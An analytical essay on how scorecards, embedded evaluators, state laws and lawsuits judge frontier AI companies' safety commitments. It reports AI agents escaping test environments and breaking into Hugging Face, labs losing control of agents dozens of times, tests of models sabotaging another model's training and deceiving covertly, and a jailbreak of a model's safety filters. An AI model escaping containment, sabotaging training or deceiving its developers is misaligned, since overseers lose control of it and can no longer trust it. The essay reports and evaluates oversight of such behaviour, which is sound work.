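Stelling and colleagues assessed how good the promises themselves were. They adapted their criteria from industries with decades of experience in managing rare disasters, such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%).

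These scores are very low, but a young industry would probably do badly against such a standard whatever its intentions. It is fairer to compare each company with what others already do. Suppose one company scores 60% for its risk officer and 10% for its limit on acceptable risk, while another scores 20% and 50%. If the two criteria count equally, each company averages 35%. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 55%. The same calculation for the twelve real frameworks and all 65 criteria gives 54%, three times the median of 18%.

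So companies could promise much more without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, which covers things like who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, and a company that borrowed all the best practices would get 75%. A poor score is harder to excuse in governance than in risk analysis, because companies can copy governance from other industries, while nobody yet has reliable ways to measure some AI risks.

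Most frameworks scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has identified yet, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing. The researchers also warned that if companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they could lower their standards together.

The results depend heavily on how demanding the questions are. METR looked for elements that frameworks have in common and found provisions on accountability in all twelve. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve at 0% for internal audit. Both findings can be right, because a sentence about the board's role counts as a provision on accountability even if the framework doesn't establish an internal audit.

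A high score on this assessment means that a company has promised a lot in terms that others can check, not that it has kept those promises. The researchers list this as a limitation of their study. xAI's limit on dishonesty was a good promise by this standard because it included a number and a named test, but the following week xAI released a model that exceeded the limit. Scores also go out of date when companies revise their policies. Anthropic earned its 34% before it dropped its implied promise to pause.

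### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader, covering six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered the evidence, and a panel that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager graded it. Each expert graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

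Anthropic got a C+ in the Summer 2026 edition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only five of the nine companies returned the questionnaire, and returning it is one of the 37 indicators.

The overall grade is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because it also covers topics such as privacy, watermarks and military contracts. Existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, counts for a sixth of the total, and no company scored above a D+ on it. Under the index's scoring method, Anthropic could have received an F in that domain and kept its overall C+.

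The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as danger approached, and that some of them now made a pause depend on their competitors. Reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks generally. One recommendation for Anthropic was to reverse its February retreat on pausing. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was still a C+, the same as in the previous edition, before the retreat. That is defensible if the new reports and other practices made up for the loss of its best-known promise, but the letter grade alone doesn't show that the promise was lost.

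This finding is about changes to promises and doesn't establish that any company broke one. One indicator concerns adherence to the Seoul commitments, but it is only one of ten in its domain.

### What a good score can miss

All three scorecards rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Published documents also can't show whether a safeguard is running. For example, someone who read Anthropic's policies in early 2026 would have learned about its biological filters but not that they were off for contractors.

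OpenAI's experience that summer shows how a company can earn a good grade for its precautions and still have a dangerous accident. The index ranked it first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. The institute had also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff began using a model widely. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The grade may well have been right about the range of tests, but a company can run an excellent range of tests in an environment that doesn't contain the models.

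Scorecards measure precautions, but the danger also depends on what the models can do. A company's score can rise from 60% to 80% while its models go from helping students with biology to helping experts plan an outbreak. If the models improve faster than the precautions, the danger will rise along with the score. A company could also reach the maximum score and then go on building stronger models.

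For the same reason, a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company's releases are especially dangerous. DeepSeek received a failing grade, but it had no model near the top ten in capability when the institute chose which companies to assess. A middling model with few safeguards might add less risk than the world's strongest model with good ones.

### Assessors at Anthropic

An assessor who works inside a company can examine material the company doesn't publish. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies had already agreed to outside assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

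Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Under the arrangement it announced on October 15, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

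Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This gives Anthropic some reason not to hide evidence just because it is embarrassing. But readers still can't judge redacted evidence for themselves, and Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence in METR's November assessment of its research.

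Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from an alarming report than a nonprofit does.

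### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16. Their assignments differ a good deal, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' announcements show.

| Assessor | Assignment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
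| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect behavior such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | Study the insides of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behavior | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

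Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, review selected internal evaluations and examine safety case documents. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and they will report publicly what they asked for and what they got. OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sent. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

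OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other private information. The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the assessment includes at least one such model. This is a serious restriction, because the most worrying model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. If Transluce found similar behavior in an internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public.

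Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Apollo will examine whether training rewards this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavorable.

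Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that monitoring was off for a week. If Apollo can't find the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over evidence that a scorecard can't provide.

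### Whether OpenAI kept its promise of access

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance.

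OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Zvi thought the program plausibly satisfied the White House Accord but fell short of Altman's promise, and hoped OpenAI would treat the pilot as a step toward keeping the promise. That seems fair, and OpenAI may still keep it. Transluce expects to carry out a broader assessment early in 2027. The shortfall doesn't make OpenAI's models more dangerous than they were before the program, and even limited access may uncover a problem the company missed.

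Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI control so much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) The article also showed that assessors need time as well as access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site and had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. A six-week pilot could also leave assessors with too little time.

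### Whether assessors check risk or compliance

Anthropic has said that it wants embedded evaluators to assess both risk and adherence to commitments. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they could find blind spots, report incidents and verify that Anthropic "is keeping its safety commitments". In practice, METR's published work, including its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, has been mainly about risk.

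METR's staff might still notice a breach, such as a model being used internally for months without a discussion that the policy required, and Anthropic couldn't veto a finding about it. But the staff would be more likely to catch breaches if someone had asked them to go through the policy line by line.

OpenAI's four assignments are about risk, especially the risk that its models act against the company's intentions or that its safeguards fail. As described, none of them is to check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. The assessors could learn a lot about how a model like Astra behaves without considering whether OpenAI should have halted the model's development under the framework.

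A third party reviews Anthropic's procedures each year to check compliance. A reviewer with access to internal records could resolve several questions that outsiders can't, such as whether Anthropic published its discussion of Claude Mythos Preview's risks on time and whether the right people approved each change to the policy before it took effect.

The reviewer would still have to interpret the text. A reviewer who accepts the Responsible Scaling Officer's readings of unclear terms will tend to clear the company in ambiguous cases. For example, if the officer had read "public deployment" narrowly, that reviewer would side with Anthropic in the dispute over whether early access for Mythos Preview's partners counted. A stricter reviewer could report both readings and say which one the company's own documents support.

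A compliance review should be easier to publish than a risk assessment, because the best evidence about a model's dangers may help someone build a weapon or help a rival catch up, while most evidence about compliance consists of dates, approvals and policy versions. A rival might learn something from the date Anthropic's staff began using a model, but Anthropic disclosed that date for Mythos Preview within six weeks. If it also published the date of each determination under its policy, outsiders could check for themselves whether it met many of its deadlines.

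## What laws and lawsuits judge

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors and can redact some of what the assessors write. A state attorney general doesn't need a company's permission to subpoena its records or ask a court for penalties. But the court has to apply the standard in the law. Some laws hold a company to its own commitments, some limit the danger it may create, and some forbid it to mislead the public about either.

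### How SB 53 binds companies to their frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about adherence. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their central duty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

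The law doesn't set the thresholds or say how strong the safeguards must be. A company could describe a weak approach to all ten subjects and satisfy this part of the law by following that approach. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

A company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This prevents the company from replacing its framework in secret, but it doesn't need anyone's approval or have to warn people who relied on the old version. Anthropic exceeded the publication requirement by releasing version 3.0 of its policy, with reasons, on the day it took effect.

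SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. It doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly misread its own framework might escape a charge of misleading people, but the text contains no similar defense for failing to follow the framework.

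The law specifies some things that the voluntary pledges left open. A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If Google released a model today and published the report 22 days later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would probably be breaking the law. Calling the release experimental wouldn't change that. Under the definitions in AGORA's copy of the law, a model is deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

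That definition also matters for Claude Mythos Preview, which some of Anthropic's partners had for several weeks before the company published anything about its risks. If the partners were mainly evaluating the model, Anthropic had not yet deployed it under SB 53. If they were already using it to find flaws in their own software, Anthropic's report on those risks may have been late, regardless of how the company interpreted "public deployment" in its own policy.

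*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and allows only the attorney general to sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law's main duties begin to apply. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so it isn't clear whether a company that goes without a promised safeguard for 60 days has committed one violation or sixty.

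SB 53 addresses danger in a few places. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report either a "specific and substantial danger" to the public or a violation of the law, so a worried engineer doesn't have to identify a violation before reporting a danger. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that people could find in similar form somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion can apply to information found in a textbook, but a company can't use it just because a competitor's model gives the same help with a pathogen.

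Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer, that counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it's debatable whether OpenAI had to report it.

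### Other laws and the reasonable-care approach

New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach from January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's.

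Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Like the yearly compliance review in Anthropic's policy, such an audit could settle questions about dates and procedures, but not whether the tests in a framework were good.

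The European Union comes closer to judging the danger itself. Companies can voluntarily use its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Companies that sign the code must decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Even if they follow every procedure, they may develop, market or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty.

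The companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so this standard consists partly of their own promises. But the European Commission can challenge their reasoning, and since August 2026 has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue under the act. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

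SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A court could have considered how well a company followed its own safety protocol, but only as evidence of care, along with the protocol's quality and how it compared with those of similar developers.

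This approach would have covered a case like Grok 4, where xAI had promised very little. A court could have asked whether a careful company would have sold a model with such high biology scores before its filters were ready. But the court would have needed its own view of how dangerous the model was. Specialists with privileged access still disagree about that, and a judge looking back after a disaster may think the danger was more obvious than it was. Newsom objected instead that the bill imposed strict rules on models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

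A federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 also focused on danger but set a much higher bar. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main subject | Who sets the standard |
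|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Adherence and honesty | The company |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Adherence and honesty | The company |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Adherence, with an outside check | The company |
| Code of Practice (EU) | In use by its signatories | Whether the risk is acceptable | The company, subject to challenge by the Commission |
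| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Whether the company took reasonable care | The courts |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous framework

SB 53 had been in force for five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence of such ability but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed all three indicator tests.

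The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered another part of OpenAI's framework, which required safeguards against misalignment in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

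OpenAI had addressed this point in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High cybersecurity rating alone required these safeguards for any internal deployment. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It promised to clarify this in a later version.

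If the High rating alone was enough, OpenAI probably broke its framework. The best evidence comes from OpenAI itself. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

OpenAI's narrower reading makes technical sense, because a model that can hack but can't carry out a long plan is unlikely to escape and keep itself running. But readers of the framework could rely only on its text. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that after reading the relevant documents he didn't find the criteria ambiguous. The Midas Project added that even if the criteria were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is a strong point, because SB 53 makes amendments easy. If OpenAI had first published a narrower rule and a justification,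 nobody could have accused it of breaking the wider one.

Even under the narrower reading, it isn't clear that OpenAI complied, because it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no threshold for it. A spokesperson said that the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

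OpenAI also placed the burden of proof differently for hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was capable of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it might well have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

This looks like an ambiguous case that leans toward a breach. SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. A court might read the unclear wording against OpenAI because the company wrote it, or accept any reasonable interpretation by the company. Either approach would affect how companies write their next frameworks.

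The California attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state had apparently announced no action over the release by early December, so there is still no precedent for how SB 53 applies when a company and its critics interpret a framework differently.

### What GPT-5.3-Codex added to the danger

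Whether OpenAI owed the safeguards is separate from whether the model was dangerous without them. In OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 of 15 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the two models did equally well in professional hacking competitions, and on one of Irregular's tests, which simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%. The release therefore probably increased what attackers could do, but it isn't clear by how much.

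Filters on customers' requests reduced this danger without removing it. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the forbidden requests in a test set. OpenAI argued that such jailbreaks were hard to discover and that it would still detect and ban many of the people who used them.

But the disputed safeguards concerned the model's own conduct inside OpenAI, so Apollo Research's tests are more relevant than the evidence about customers. When Apollo told the model to sabotage another model's training, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Covert deception remained about as rare as in earlier models. If these scores matched the chance that a real attempt at sabotage would succeed, and attempts were as frequent as before, the risk would have risen by about a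 third (0.88 / 0.66 ≈ 1.33). The true figure could be very different, because the tasks were short and didn't measure whether the model could hide its work from a monitor. Apollo thought the improvement might weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do harm.

OpenAI may well have broken its framework in February without adding much danger, because a one-third increase in a very small risk is still very small. The larger concern was whether the company was ready for its next models. It had acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use couldn't prevent harm. Five months later, stronger models broke into Hugging Face from an OpenAI test that the company wasn't watching closely enough. Safeguards built for GPT-5.3-Codex might have helped, but the break-in happened during an evaluation, which a rule about internal deployment may not have covered.

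### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". Broadly, the unfair competition claim is about misleading the public and the public nuisance claim is about endangering it, though the two overlap.

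A public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing let its agents get into other organizations' systems, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A court would have to consider how likely such incidents are, how much damage they could do, and how useful the risky tests were. It wouldn't matter whether OpenAI had promised anything, so a company with no safety framework could lose on the same grounds.

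The state alleges that for weeks before the break-in, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, since 80 losses of control in a thousand tests would be far worse than 80 in ten million.

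OpenAI's account of the break-in may help the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the company calling it evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But the known harm so far is small compared with the harm the state fears, so much of the nuisance claim depends on predicting future harm.

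California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state relies partly on OpenAI's public statements, alleging that the company repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court would have to compare what OpenAI said with what it did, much as critics do when they check whether a company kept its commitments. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools, which could weaken its defense if it told the public otherwise. It could reply that "robust" monitoring never meant complete monitoring, or that some of its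 assurances concerned only its released products.

The court could accept one claim and reject the other. It might find the assurances false but the danger too small or speculative to be a nuisance, or find the testing dangerous but the assurances too vague to deceive anyone.

The state sued under laws much older than SB 53, which the complaint's title page doesn't list. The state could use those laws because SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of the claim under that law.

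California wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, along with any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Penalties would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once against both the OpenAI Foundation and its company, but $5 billion if each of a million misled Californians counted instead. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect catastrophic risk more than either sum.

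OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company took misalignment seriously, had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it since the break-in, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models. That might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it doesn't make the testing safe or the assurances accurate.

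The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). OpenAI said afterward that it would provide information about the break-in and its response. The state now alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, which could reveal more about the risk than anything OpenAI has published. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed the case.

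In the same month, four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues mainly that the companies' AI is dangerous, claiming that they don't understand their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The nonprofits may have trouble getting the court to hear their case, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property.

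### The incentive to promise less

Under SB 53, the state can penalize a company for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving the promise out. Suppose one company writes that it will pause training until its safeguards pass an outside test, and another writes that it may consider pausing. Only the first risks a penalty if it keeps training before its safeguards pass, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to adopt the second company's weaker wording.

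Some events since the law took effect fit this pattern. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it promised to write its narrower reading into the framework. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 came into force. xAI kept its numerical limit on dishonesty in the framework it wrote to comply with the law, then removed the number six months later. But each change has another plausible explanation. Anthropic had been debating its revision for a year, and xAI's limit was a poor measure of danger. The evidence is too weak to conclude that the law caused any of these changes.

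The fine is also too small to be a likely cause. Suppose that waiting for a promised safeguard would cost a company $50 million in sales. If it launches anyway and pays the $1 million maximum for one violation, it is still $49 million better off. A $100 million fine would make breaking the promise more expensive than waiting, but it would also make companies much more reluctant to write such promises and give them more reason to remove demanding ones from their frameworks.

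A company can also separate its legal duties from its voluntary promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 that was separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating them might let a company keep making ambitious promises without legal risk, which would be better than dropping them. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the state might argue that the voluntary policy is binding too.

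SB 53 makes it harder for a company to promise less without anyone noticing. The company has to cover all ten subjects, publish each material change and give a reason for it. The ban on misleading statements should also discourage companies from telling customers and recruits that a weak framework is strong. These rules help only if someone reads the changes and cares about them.

A more direct remedy is a law that sets minimum requirements, such as an outside test before the release of any model above a certain level of ability. A company couldn't avoid these requirements by rewriting its framework. But legislators may choose badly, for the same reasons Karnofsky thinks companies do, and a law takes longer to correct than a company policy.

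A standard based on danger would also reduce the incentive, since a company could be liable whatever it had promised. But it might lead other executives to say less in public about how dangerous their models could be, because the nonprofits are using the companies' own warnings against them. A law would need to protect honest risk reports, or at least punish concealment more severely than an alarming admission.

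States can sometimes get firmer commitments by bargaining. Not For Private Gain reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when it wanted to restructure its business. One requires the directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. OpenAI needed the two states to let the restructuring go ahead, so it couldn't just write a weaker promise. Most companies releasing a model don't need anything comparable from a state, so this method will rarely be available.
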